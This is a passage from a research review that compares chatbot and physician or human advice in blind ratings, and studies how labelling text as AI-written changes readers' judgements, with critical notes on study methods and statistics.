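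Ayers and colleagues and the Hannover team both tested GPT-3.5 and asked which response was better. In both studies, ChatGPT wrote far more than the doctors (a median of 186 words against 77 in Hannover). Raters preferred ChatGPT in nearly four in five judgements on the forum questions but in almost none in Hannover, so length alone can't be enough to win raters over. The Hannover questions were harder, and almost all concerned an individual patient. The human answers there were also better prepared, since a team drafted each one, a senior physician approved it, and the work typically took between 30 minutes and two hours.

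Doctors don't always do better on hard questions, however. Krichevsky and colleagues describe a Danish study of a similar service in which raters judged GPT-3.5's answers at least as good as the physicians' in 39 of 49 cases, and GPT-4's in 48 of 49. The raters were neither blinded nor independent, so the study is weaker evidence, though bias could explain these results only if it favoured the chatbots.

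Some studies use questions that chatbots are likely to answer well. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026) used general questions about weight-loss surgery, chosen because the researchers expected chatbots to answer them correctly. The chatbots scored higher than an expert group for both accuracy and completeness. This is a fair test of the questions people type into a search engine, but it doesn't show how chatbots would handle a complicated case.

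#### A book by specialists

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with a published Chinese question-and-answer book on inflammatory bowel disease, a higher written standard than a forum reply. Eight senior specialists led the writing of the book, with contributions from 55 other practitioners and five experienced patients. Three doctors and three patients compared the two sets of answers to all 263 questions. They chose ChatGPT's 48.4% of the time (interval 45.9% to 50.9%), which is indistinguishable from an even split. Overall quality scores were also nearly identical, at 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the book. ChatGPT had a clear lead only on completeness.

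Although the result was a tie, the doctors and patients rated the answers differently. The doctors thought the book's answers were more accurate and saw no difference in empathy, while the patients found the book more empathetic. Given how many comparisons the researchers made, the accuracy result (p = 0.02) could easily be chance, but the patients' empathy result (p = 0.003) is less likely to be. ChatGPT also did worse on a run of 20 questions that doctors and patients had answered together. This may be because people who had lived with the disease knew what a new patient needed to hear, but 20 questions is a small sample.

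The method favoured each side in some ways. The researchers gave ChatGPT up to three hints when it misunderstood a question. But the three doctors who rated the answers also co-wrote the study. The researchers required that patients had not read the book but mention no such rule for the doctors, who may have recognised some of its answers.

#### Explanations and treatment decisions

The most informative of these studies, *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared two kinds of question with the same model and raters. It used 4,257 written consultations from 17 Chinese oncologists, along with GPT-4's answers to the same patients. The patients wanted something explained, such as a symptom or a scan, in 2,364 of the consultations and help with a treatment decision in the other 1,893. Twenty cancer patients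 and a panel of three oncologists rated the answers.

On explanations, the patients rated about 78% of the doctors' answers and about 78% of GPT-4's as at least moderately trustworthy. On treatment decisions, the share rose to 93.3% for the doctors and fell to 50.7% for GPT-4.

The difference in accuracy doesn't explain this fall. The oncologists judged 98.0% of the doctors' treatment answers fully accurate and 96.9% of GPT-4's. Bai and colleagues report this difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), but a chi-square test on their published counts gives p ≈ 0.09. The accuracy gap was larger for explanations (95.1% against 92.4%), yet patients trusted the doctors' and GPT-4's explanations equally.

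The patients did find GPT-4's treatment answers less complete, rating 64.7% of them at least moderately complete, against 88.1% of the doctors'. The set-up may have contributed. GPT-4 received the patient's messages in order but none of the doctor's, so it had to guess what the doctor had asked when a patient was replying to a question. Some of the doctors were also writing to people they already treated. Both disadvantages probably matter more for questions about treatment than for questions about what a test result means. Another weakness is that there were only 20 patient raters, who each judged about 426 consultations.

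The two panels disagreed sharply about empathy. The table shows the share of answers each panel rated in the top two of five categories.

| | Oncologists rating doctors | Oncologists rating GPT-4 | Patients rating doctors | Patients rating GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 6% | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| Treatment decisions | 30% | 47% | 70% | 17% |

The oncologists rated GPT-4's explanations as far more empathetic than their colleagues', while the patients slightly preferred the doctors'. On treatment decisions, one panel leaned toward GPT-4 and the other toward the doctors. Most of the studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review relied at least partly on health professionals to judge empathy, so such disagreement is a serious problem for the review's pooled figure.

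Patients rated doctors' answers as more empathetic in that study and in the bowel-disease study, but they favored GPT-4's in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024). Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues took 100 questions from a German website where an expert panel of physicians answers the public, and asked 64 patients and 15 specialists to rate the panel's answers and GPT-4's. The patients rated GPT-4's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the panel's 2.70. They also thought GPT-4's answers would have helped them more (4.04 against 2.98). The specialists agreed on both points and also rated GPT-4's answers as more correct (4.51 against 3.55).

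In one lupus study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the pattern depended on the language. In Chinese, rheumatologists found GPT-4's answers more empathetic than those of other rheumatologists, while patients saw no reliable difference. In English, patients preferred GPT-4 and rheumatologists saw no difference. Doctors as a group don't seem to favor their own profession. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses* (2026), physicians ranked answers from GPT-4 and Meta AI above those of verified physicians, whatever their region or years of experience.

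A rater's expertise therefore doesn't predict whether they will prefer chatbots or clinicians. It matters more for how well they detect errors. In Hannover, the specialist with 23 years of experience found more errors than either junior colleague, in both sets of answers. Chatbots have usually done best when raters judged manner or completeness, which anyone can assess by reading. Their results on accuracy are mixed. They were ahead on the German website, level in the bowel-disease book, and far behind in Hannover.

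### Were the doctors trying?

The doctors in the forum studies were unpaid, and a 17-word reply typed between other tasks doesn't show how well a doctor can answer. PsyPost raised this objection to the study by Ayers and colleagues in *ChatGPT gives better answers to health-related questions than human physicians, study finds*, questioning how much effort physicians put into replies on a free forum and suggesting that full effort would have changed the results.

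Of the 13 studies pooled in Howcroft and colleagues' review, the five that drew on public forums have an average effect of 1.31. The other eight, which mostly used messages from hospitals and clinics, average 0.62, or 0.42 without the study of complaints. These are simple averages of a few very different studies, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if the objection were right.

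Clinicians answered their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. In one, the dermatology study by Reynolds and colleagues, raters preferred the clinicians. In the other, which used messages to an internal medicine practice, GPT-4 led by 0.48, well below its average. Both results, and the even split against the carefully edited book, fit the idea that doctors write better when they know the patient and are responsible for the outcome. In the Hannover study too, the humans were doing their normal job and had enough time to do it properly.

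The conditions in which doctors write forum replies don't fully explain why raters prefer chatbots. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared 20 primary care physicians with AMIE, an experimental Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. These physicians were taking part in a study rather than answering strangers in their spare time, and they could ask questions before giving advice, which the writers of forum replies usually can't. Over 149 scenarios, the actors who played the patients rated AMIE higher on 24 of 26 measures, and specialist physicians rated it higher on 28 of 32. However, the primary care physicians were at a disadvantage because they weren't used to consulting by text chat.

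How much the objection matters also depends on where a person would otherwise get advice. Someone who can see a good doctor promptly learns little from a comparison with Reddit, but the short answers of tired volunteers are the right comparison for someone who would otherwise post on the forum.

### Newer models

Few blind comparisons test models newer than GPT-4. Of those that do, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the forum study, in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. They collected 50 questions posted on r/AskDocs in mid-2025, each with the most upvoted reply from a user tagged as a physician, and gave the questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four doctors rated every answer on ten criteria, including accuracy, safety, empathy and clarity.

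Over 90% of the ratings for Gemini were positive on nine of the ten criteria, and GPT-5 reached that level on seven. At least 45% of the ratings for the physicians' replies were negative on nine criteria. The physicians did significantly worse than the models on every criterion except citing sources, on which none of them did well.

Chatbots evidently still lead on this forum after the change of models, but the size of their lead is hard to interpret. Cornelisse and colleagues wrote the criteria for AI output, and a short forum reply will almost inevitably fail a test of completeness. They left the formatting and links in place, so the raters could probably tell which answers came from a chatbot. They say they included the physicians' replies as examples of what is publicly available, not as a benchmark of physicians' performance.

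Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, found a less favourable result for the models. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, and report that no model surpassed physicians on knowledge-related criteria. But they simulated the expert assessment, so it is weak evidence of what clinicians would prefer. The study also included real patients, who favoured physicians' answers that a model had rewritten, for their clarity and emotional tone.

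*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these newer studies set in a working clinic. In 2025, 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston chatted with a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Three clinical evaluators later compared AMIE's possible diagnoses and management plan with those of the doctor or nurse practitioner who saw the patient, without knowing which was which.

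The evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). AMIE may not have scored higher because the evaluators were judging clinical content rather than a letter to a patient, so a warm or thorough manner could have little effect on the ratings.

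However, the two sets of diagnoses were not independent, because clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of their diagnoses. They did not see its management plan, so their lead on practicality and cost is easier to attribute to their own judgment. They had also met the patient, in person or by video or phone, while AMIE had only the chat.

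## How much does preference change when readers are told who wrote the advice?

Outside experiments, people usually know whether a chatbot wrote the advice, so preferences in blind tests may not match people's choices in practice. The best test of the difference is the ethics experiment by Meincke and colleagues, in which telling readers who wrote the advice reduced how often they chose GPT-4's over Kwame Anthony Appiah's from 53.7% to 46.8% of the time.

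### Ethical dilemmas

This seven-point difference can be attributed to disclosure because only the labels differed between the two groups, but it is modest. Each participant judged five dilemmas, and the average participant picked GPT-4's letter 2.7 times with the names hidden and 2.3 times with the names showing. The odds ratio is 1.38, and its 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.73 corresponds to roughly 2 to 12 percentage points. Disclosure moved the majority from the model to the columnist only because preferences were already close to an even split when the names were hidden.

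The estimate is less precise than the researchers had planned. They calculated that their sample would give them a 97% chance of detecting a change from 60% to 65%, but the actual standard error implies a chance of about 45%. Studies with such low statistical power tend to overestimate the effects they detect, so the true change may be smaller than seven points. It could also be larger, because a programming error removed the planned attention checks and inattentive participants would have pulled the estimate towards zero. None of the 20 dilemmas stood out when the researchers plotted the effect of disclosure on each one, so the result doesn't depend on a few odd dilemmas.

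Participants also rated each letter's usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's letters scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's when the names were hidden, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.08). Appiah's scored 0.28 points higher when the names were shown (p < 0.001). The published coefficients imply that disclosure lowered GPT-4's ratings by about 0.15 points and raised Appiah's by about 0.24, although the drop for GPT-4 is not statistically significant on its own. Disclosure labeled both letters, so the seven-point change in choices combines the effects of the AI label and the human label.

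The blind ratings were just as close in the pilot study, where participants who chose directly between two letters picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. Meincke and colleagues also conclude from the pilot that experts value GPT-4's advice as highly as Appiah's, but only 17 experts, all ethics scholars or clergy, took part. Six rated letters one at a time and 11 compared pairs. Those 11 chose GPT-4's letter 55.5% of the time, with a confidence interval from about a third to three-quarters, so they could have strongly preferred either GPT-4's letters or Appiah's.

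#### Before and after reading

People who chose an adviser before reading anything picked the AI 27.4% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who had read both letters with the writers named (odds ratio 2.62). Reading the advice may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups were also asked different questions. A person might want to talk to a human about an unfaithful partner and still think the chatbot wrote the more useful letter.

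Other research suggests that the wording matters. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know*, people generally prefer human advice when making a decision themselves, but show no significant preference when judging content as bystanders. If that pattern holds for ethical advice, some of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% would have happened even if the letters had been mediocre. To find out how much, researchers would need another group to read both named letters and then say whom they would rather get advice from.

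The experiment also can't show that any individual's trust grew. The two groups contained different people, and nobody answered both before and after reading or came back for a second session. Knowledge at Wharton nevertheless reported that participants who at first resisted the chatbot's advice became more accepting when they saw its quality, and that people trust AI guidance more as they are exposed to it more.

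### Dating advice

For *Me vs. the machine?*, Merrick Osborne and Erica Bailey asked 95 online workers, and ChatGPT, what they would say to a friend who struggled to be authentic when dating. In Study 2, another 168 workers each read ChatGPT's answer and a randomly chosen human answer without knowing who wrote either. On seven-point scales, they rated ChatGPT's answer higher for quality (6.02 against 4.98, d = 0.54), effectiveness (5.89 against 5.23) and authenticity (6.01 against 5.62). The results followed the same pattern in two further studies with Claude and Gemini.

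Some of the 95 workers who wrote the human answers may have pasted in a chatbot's answer. The paper's example of a human answer includes a sentence that begins "Emphasizing shared interests and values fosters authentic connections", which is not how most people talk about a friend's love life. If some answers were pasted in, the blind comparison probably understates the gap between ChatGPT and people writing for themselves.

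Study 3 tested the label. All 527 participants read the ChatGPT answer from Study 2. Half read that ChatGPT had written it, and half that another online worker had. The AI label brought lower ratings on every measure:

| | Told "ChatGPT" | Told "online worker" | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 5.41 | 5.74 | 0.30 |
| Effectiveness | 5.30 | 5.85 | 0.45 |
| Authenticity | 5.02 | 5.78 | 0.59 |
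| Would recommend it to others | 5.32 | 5.72 | 0.33 |

This isn't a test of disclosure, because half the participants saw a false human label and nobody read the answer without a label.

In Study 2, people rated the same answer without a label and gave it 6.02 for quality, which is higher than either figure in Study 3. This doesn't show that both labels lowered the rating, because the raters in Study 2 came from a different recruitment website and read ChatGPT's answer alongside a weaker human one, which could have made it look better.

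Authenticity ratings fell most, but they are the hardest to interpret. A reader may think that advice from a machine can't be authentic, however good it is, and mark it down on that scale alone. The wording may also have drawn attention to authenticity, as the researchers acknowledge. The friend's question contained the word "authentic", and ChatGPT's answer began with "Authenticity". The drop in quality ratings is better evidence that people thought less of the advice itself.

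Studies 4 and 5 support the same conclusion with a different task. Participants wrote their own advice to the friend, then rated both it and ChatGPT's answer. The 364 people in Study 4 knew that ChatGPT had written the answer, and they rated its quality about the same as their own (5.60 against 5.47). The 380 in Study 5 thought that another worker had written it, and they rated its quality higher than their own (6.01 against 5.34, d = 0.47). They also found it more effective (d = 0.25), although the paper's text swaps these two effect sizes. ChatGPT's quality score was 0.41 points lower under the true label, close to the 0.33 in Study 3. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so this comparison is a useful check rather than a second experiment on labels.

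The paper gives a total sample of 1,195, but its five samples add up to 1,722. The difference is the 527 people in Study 3, so Osborne and Bailey probably added that study later and forgot to update the total. This error doesn't affect the results. A more serious limitation is that all the ratings of ChatGPT in Studies 2 to 5 are based on one four-sentence answer to one question.

### General questions

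*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) used more varied texts. The study took 25 popular questions from Quora, a general question-and-answer site, and Stack Overflow, one for programmers. Each question had a human answer and answers from four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1). Participants saw up to five questions and, for each, chose between the human answer and one model's. Of the 846 people in the final sample, 401 saw whether a human or an AI had written each answer and 445 did not.

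Few of the questions ask for advice. One asks how good Ozempic is for weight loss and another how to undo a change in a programming tool, but most are like "What started WWII?" or "Is the earth flat?". The design is still useful because, like the ethics experiment, it compares truthful labels with no labels.

Disclosure slightly reduced a large preference for the AI's answers. People chose the human answer 29% of the time without labels and 33% with them. Those who knew which answer was the AI's still chose it in about two-thirds of cases, although the paper's full title says that users favour the models' content "Until They Know It's AI".

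The paper's main regression gives the effect as a coefficient of 0.109, which is a change in log odds and so hard to read directly. For a small coefficient β, the change in a percentage that starts at p is approximately:

$$\Delta p \approx \beta \times p(1-p)$$

Near an even split, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the coefficient amounts to 2.7 percentage points. At a share of about 30%, as in this experiment, it amounts to about 2.3 points. The raw gap is larger, at 3.6 points, partly because the regression adjusts for age, education and other characteristics and leaves out about 15% of the choices.

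#### Length and reading time

The human answers averaged 265 words, and the models' averages ranged from 283 for Claude to 351 for Llama. On humanities questions the difference was much bigger, with 169 words for the humans and 304 for GPT-4o. Some people may have chosen the models' answers because they were longer, so the 71% share without labels is a poor measure of how much better the content was. Length is less of a problem when measuring the effect of disclosure, since readers with and without labels chose from the same set of answers.

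Participants can't have read most of these answers closely. They spent an average of 6.6 minutes on the whole survey, and a typical person made four or five choices, each between answers totalling almost 600 words. To read everything, they would have needed to read about 400 words a minute, with no time to think or answer questions about themselves. People who skim may rely more on length, layout and labels than people who want to solve a problem of their own.

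#### Doubtful standard errors

The regression coefficient has a published standard error of 0.051, which makes it just significant at the 5% level. Parshakov and colleagues calculated this error by clustering the data by gender, treating all the women as one group of related observations and all the men as another. The method estimates uncertainty from how much the results vary between clusters, and two or three clusters provide very little information about that variation.

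MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb's guide *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that standard errors based on few clusters tend to be too small, "sometimes much too small". It also advises clustering at the level at which treatment was assigned. Here each person was randomly assigned to see the labels or not, so each person should have been a cluster.

By a rough calculation, if all 3,206 choices in the regression were independent, the standard error would be about 0.077, and an effect of 0.109 or more would turn up by chance about 15% of the time. Each person made several choices, and allowing for that would normally increase the standard error. The simple comparison of 29% with 33% gives a lower p-value, about 0.02, if the choices are independent. It rises to about 0.07 if the correlation between one person's choices is 0.2, an invented but plausible figure.

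The paper's claim that disclosure affected men but not women is even weaker, because it depends on a standard error of 0.017, which would normally require more than 20 times as many choices as the researchers had. Their experiment is best read as weak evidence of a small shift towards human answers, in the same direction as the shift in the ethics experiment.

### Medical advice

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) presented the same text under three labels. They wrote four short online exchanges in which a patient asks about giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. ChatGPT 3.5 drafted the replies, and a physician edited, expanded and checked them. Participants read all four exchanges, believing that the replies came from a physician, an AI chatbot, or a physician working with AI.

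In the first study, with 350 people per label, readers rated advice slightly lower for empathy (d = 0.27) and reliability (d = 0.28) when it was labeled as coming from AI rather than a physician. Ratings of how easy the advice was to understand didn't differ.

Compared with the physician label, the combined label lowered ratings for empathy (d = 0.26) and reliability (d = 0.29) as much as the AI label did. This is surprising because many proposals for medical chatbots depend on a doctor checking the output, yet mentioning a doctor alongside the AI did not raise ratings here. The combined label was also the only true one of the three, since a physician and ChatGPT had produced every reply together.

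A second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, replicated these results. It also found that people were less willing to follow the advice when they believed AI had been involved (d of at least 0.31). But when participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies, 18.5% did so after the AI label, 19.3% after the physician label and 22.9% after the combined one. Neither the AI group nor the combined group differed significantly from the physician group. Saving a link takes little effort and may reflect curiosity more than trust, but the result suggests that people may try a chatbot even if they rate its advice lower.

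Reis and colleagues had no unlabelled group either, but comparing two labels may be the right test for a hospital. A reply sent through a patient's account with their doctor appears to come from the doctor unless it is labelled otherwise, so adding "written by AI" would change who the patient thinks wrote it.

### Relationship and financial advice

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, compared an AI label, a human label and no label on 100 pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Each participant rated five texts, all under the same label. The average ratings for overall quality, on a five-point scale, were:

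| | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote it | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| A person wrote it | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |

Without labels, GPT-4's advice led by 0.48 points. With truthful labels on both kinds of text, it would still lead, but by 0.27 points (3.91 against 3.64), so disclosure removed a little under half of the lead. The overall effect of the labels missed the strict significance threshold that Festor and colleagues had set (p = 0.038 against 0.01), so they count it as no effect.

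The unlabelled column is the least reliable part of the table. The researchers excluded 288 of the 931 people who started because they couldn't correctly recall what they had read about who wrote the advice. Equal assignment would have put about 310 people in each group, but only 155 remained in the group without a label, compared with 268 under the AI label and 218 under the human one. Those 155 had noticed that the instructions gave no author, so they may be unusually careful readers.

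In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers dropped the unlabelled group, repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. The label now clearly affected quality ratings, which averaged 3.91 under the human label and 3.60 under the AI label (d = 0.26). The gap was nearly twice as large as in the first experiment, most likely because the label was more prominent. If so, a line of small print under a chatbot's reply would have less effect than most of these experiments suggest.

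Truthful disclosure did not visibly harm ratings of financial advice in one experiment. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, recruited 285 Americans to rate advice on eight decisions, such as paying off a credit card or buying travel insurance. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 wrote the original advice. The researchers rewrote it by hand in the styles of a financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. One group saw labels that matched the style, one saw labels that didn't, and one saw no labels.

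Readers who were told that the AI version came from an AI rated it slightly higher on all ten measures than readers who saw no label. The difference was statistically significant only for how well the advice fitted the person's situation (d = 0.40). The label raised the overall quality rating by 0.30 points out of 7, which could be chance. False human labels raised it by about 0.40, only 0.10 more than the true label.

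Perhaps the 92 people in the unlabelled group happened to be harsher judges of the AI version. That is a simpler explanation than every label, true or false, having raised ratings of the same advice. Even so, the results show no sign of the penalty found in most of the other experiments. *Trustworthy FinAInce*, a second paper on the same participants, combined some of the ratings into broader scores and again found no significant difference between an AI label and no label. The matching labels were only partly truthful, though, because no financial planner or forum user wrote the texts attributed to them.

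Two larger research projects support the same conclusion. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) reports that an AI label did not lower ratings of content. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, with an AI label, a human label or no label. The arguments moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect or how accurate people thought the arguments were. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. But readers need less trust to accept an argument about whether colleges should pay student athletes than to accept advice about their own health or marriage.

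### Disclosure and mislabelling compared

Whether disclosure reverses a preference depends largely on the size of the model's lead. In the ethics experiment, telling readers who wrote the advice lowered the log odds that they preferred GPT-4's by about 0.28. On the general questions, where the models got 71% of choices before disclosure, the same drop would have left them with about 65%, close to the 67% they got. Disclosure can therefore remove a model's narrow majority against a strong columnist, but a model that leads comfortably against strangers on the internet will usually keep its majority. In the donation chats that Maier and colleagues studied, people rated an openly identified model well above other participants.

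The table's middle column shows what happened when researchers named the true authors instead of saying nothing. The last column shows how much lower people rated advice when it was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written. The effects in the last column are more consistent than those in the middle one.

| Study and type of advice | True authors named, compared with no label | AI label, compared with human label |
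|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues, ethical dilemmas | Model's share of choices fell from 53.7% to 46.8% | Not tested |
| Parshakov and colleagues, general questions | Models' share of choices fell from 71% to 67% | Not tested |
| Schneiders and colleagues, legal advice | Model's lead fell from 0.49 to 0.12 points out of 9 (weak evidence) | Not tested |
| Festor and colleagues, relationships, first experiment | Model's lead fell from 0.48 to 0.27 points out of 5 (not significant) | Quality of model's advice 0.22 points lower out of 5 (not significant) |
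| Festor and colleagues, relationships, second experiment | Not tested | Quality of all advice 0.31 points lower out of 5 (d = 0.26) |
| Kapadia and colleagues, personal finance | Quality of model's advice rose by 0.30 points out of 7 (not significant) | Quality of model's advice about 0.10 points lower out of 7 |
| Osborne and Bailey, dating, Study 3 | Not tested | Quality of model's advice 0.33 points lower out of 7 (d = 0.30) |
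| Reis and colleagues, medical advice, first study | Not tested | Empathy d = 0.27 lower, reliability d = 0.28 lower |
| Ruben and colleagues, medical advice | Not tested | Empathy of model's advice 0.35 points lower out of 5 |

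## Does the label hurt the machine or help the human, and what do readers guess when there is no label?

A model's lead over human writers usually shrinks when readers are told who wrote the advice, for at least three possible reasons. Readers may rate advice lower because a machine wrote it, or higher because a person did. They may also think less of a machine as an author without thinking any less of its advice.

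Comparing labelled scores with unlabelled ones could in principle separate the first two explanations. If readers penalise machines, an AI label should lower a model's scores, and a human label should not change a person's. If readers credit people, the human label should raise scores and the AI label should have no effect. The third explanation, which concerns the questions researchers ask, predicts that labels will affect whether readers find the author knowledgeable, but not whether they find the text credible or intend to follow it.

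The comparison with unlabelled scores has a weakness, because it depends on who readers assume wrote the unlabelled advice. Suppose that believing a machine wrote the advice lowers its score by 0.3 points, and that nothing else matters. If all readers of unlabelled advice assume a human wrote it, the AI label lowers the score by 0.3 and the human label has no effect. If a third of them already assume a machine wrote it, the unlabelled average starts 0.1 lower, so the AI label lowers it by only 0.2 and the human label raises it by 0.1. Part of the penalty for machine authorship then looks like a benefit of the human label.

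In 2023, most readers probably assumed a human author. Aharoni and colleagues had 286 people compare GPT-4's moral judgements with students', then asked them who they thought had written the judgements. Only seven suspected a machine. Readers may be less likely to assume a human author now. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) ranked online comments with no stated source last, and often called them suspicious or hard to evaluate. Comparing them with labelled comments makes the missing label more noticeable, but readers may no longer treat unlabelled text as neutral.

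### The author and the advice

Böhm and colleagues tested the third explanation by asking about the author and the text separately. In Study 1, 1,003 Americans each read one answer to a question about a public problem, such as global warming or pandemic preparedness. The human answers came from published interviews with experts. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, answered the same questions at a similar length. Half the readers learned, truthfully, that the author was a "human expert" or a "knowledgeable artificial intelligence bot", and the rest learned nothing about the author. Their average ratings of the author's competence, out of 7, were:

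| | No label | True author named |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 5.35 | 4.95 |
| An expert wrote it | 5.32 | 5.47 |

Disclosure lowered ChatGPT's rating by 0.40 points and raised the experts' by 0.15. Only the first change is statistically significant, so Böhm and colleagues attribute the effect more to aversion to AI than to appreciation of humans. But that doesn't establish that the two changes differ in size. The published figures imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between 0.40 and 0.15, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.34 for the experts' gain. The result leans towards a penalty for AI, but the label may also have helped the experts.

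Studies 2a and 2b used only ChatGPT's advice, on personal goals. The 501 people in Study 2a chose the goal that mattered most to them (most often saving money), while the 800 in Study 2b received one at random. Disclosure again lowered the author's competence rating, from 5.67 to 5.24 in Study 2a and from 5.62 to 5.32 in Study 2b. It did not significantly affect ratings of the content or willingness to share it in any of the three studies, or people's intention to follow the advice, which only the last two studies measured.

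#### What the equivalence tests show

A small or noisy study can miss a real effect, so a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether an effect is too small to matter. They first choose the smallest effect that would matter, then test the assumption that the true effect is at least that large. If the data would be surprising under that assumption (p below 0.05), they reject it and treat the effect as negligible. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the data fit both no effect and one large enough to matter.

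Böhm and colleagues set the smallest effect of interest at 1% of the variation in ratings. When researchers compare two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.2. The p-values from their equivalence tests were:

| | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the content | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Willingness to share | 0.002 | 0.105 | 0.029 |
| Intention to follow | Not asked | 0.066 | 0.110 |

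Five of the eight tests, including all three for content, support the claim of no meaningful effect. The two tests of intention to follow the advice do not. The differences were small, at most about 0.11 standard deviations, but the studies were not large enough to rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Intention to follow the advice is the outcome that matters most in practice, and Reis and colleagues found that people were less willing to follow medical advice they believed involved AI.

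The threshold of 1% of the variation was also looser in Study 1 than it looks. The researchers tested whether disclosure changed the gap between ChatGPT's texts and the experts', and in that comparison 1% corresponds to a change of about 0.4 standard deviations. The medical and dating experiments found differences of just under 0.3 standard deviations between AI and human labels, so an effect of that size could have counted as negligible in Study 1.

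According to the paper's description of the procedure, people in the labelled conditions rated the content without knowing who had written it. If that were true, the label could not have affected their ratings, which would undermine the content results. The sentence was probably meant to describe the unlabelled conditions, because participants answered the questions about the author and the content in random order.

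Other experiments only partly support the third explanation. In *Revealing the source*, people who knew the sources rated human answers to mental health questions as more authentic than ChatGPT's (37.66 against 34.85), but saw no significant difference in professionalism or practicality. When the same researchers had hidden the sources, participants rated ChatGPT's answers as more authentic. Authenticity, like competence, is largely a judgement about the author, so these results resemble Böhm and colleagues'.

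But labels sometimes affect opinions of the advice too. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, people who saw the AI label were less likely to think that the author had felt similar emotions (3.08 against 3.41 out of 5). They also expected to be less satisfied with the advice if they received it themselves. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) reports that labels slightly affected ratings of health messages but did not change how people ranked them.

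### Credit for human writers

In an experiment on marketing copy, people rated texts higher when they knew humans had written them, but not lower when they knew AI had. GPT-4 and ten professional writers from a large consulting firm wrote adverts for five products, such as an air fryer, and messages for five campaigns, such as one for washing hands more often. The writers also finished GPT-4's drafts, and GPT-4 finished theirs. Each of the 1,203 participants rated ten texts, all produced in the same way. One group learned nothing about who wrote the texts, and another learned how each text had been produced.

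Without labels, people were more satisfied with GPT-4's texts than with the professionals'. Telling them that a professional had written a text raised their satisfaction with it by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and the price they would pay for it by about 20%. It also made them more interested in the products and more persuaded by the campaigns. Labels made no significant difference to how people rated texts that GPT-4 had written or helped to write. The researchers called this pattern human favouritism and found no evidence of aversion to AI.

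The rise in satisfaction is small, and the statistical evidence for it is doubtful. The published figures imply a standard error of 0.03 points. About 200 people gave ten ratings each for this comparison. If the ratings were independent and had a standard deviation of 1.2 (an assumed but plausible figure), the standard error would be about 0.05. If each person's ratings had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, it would be about 0.09, as large as the rise.

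The label named a professional from one of the world's best consulting firms, so it is also hard to tell whether people were crediting humans or experts. The researchers tried to rule out the second possibility by telling another group that the texts came from these professionals, GPT-4 or both, but not which had written each one. This did not raise the group's ratings of the professionals' texts. But people might still rate a text higher when told that an expert wrote that particular one.

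A more basic limitation is that none of the texts was advice about a reader's own problem. Participants imagined they were sellers and decided how satisfied they were with the copy and how much to pay for it. Someone might reasonably pay more for a professional's text because it takes more work to produce, even without expecting it to be better.

Some readers do give credit for human work, though. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant who learned that a person had written a report without AI found the author "very intelligent, capable, and sincere" and rated the report highly for that reason. This effect of the reader's opinion of the author on the rating would make the second and third explanations hard to separate.

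Experiments on advice have had mixed results. In the ethics experiment by Meincke and colleagues, disclosure raised the columnist's ratings more than it lowered GPT-4's. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, disclosure lowered the ratings of GPT-4's relationship advice and barely changed those of human advice. The human label may help more when the writer is an expert, as in the ethics and marketing experiments, than when the writer is an ordinary person. None of these researchers set out to test that, and the differences are small enough to be chance.

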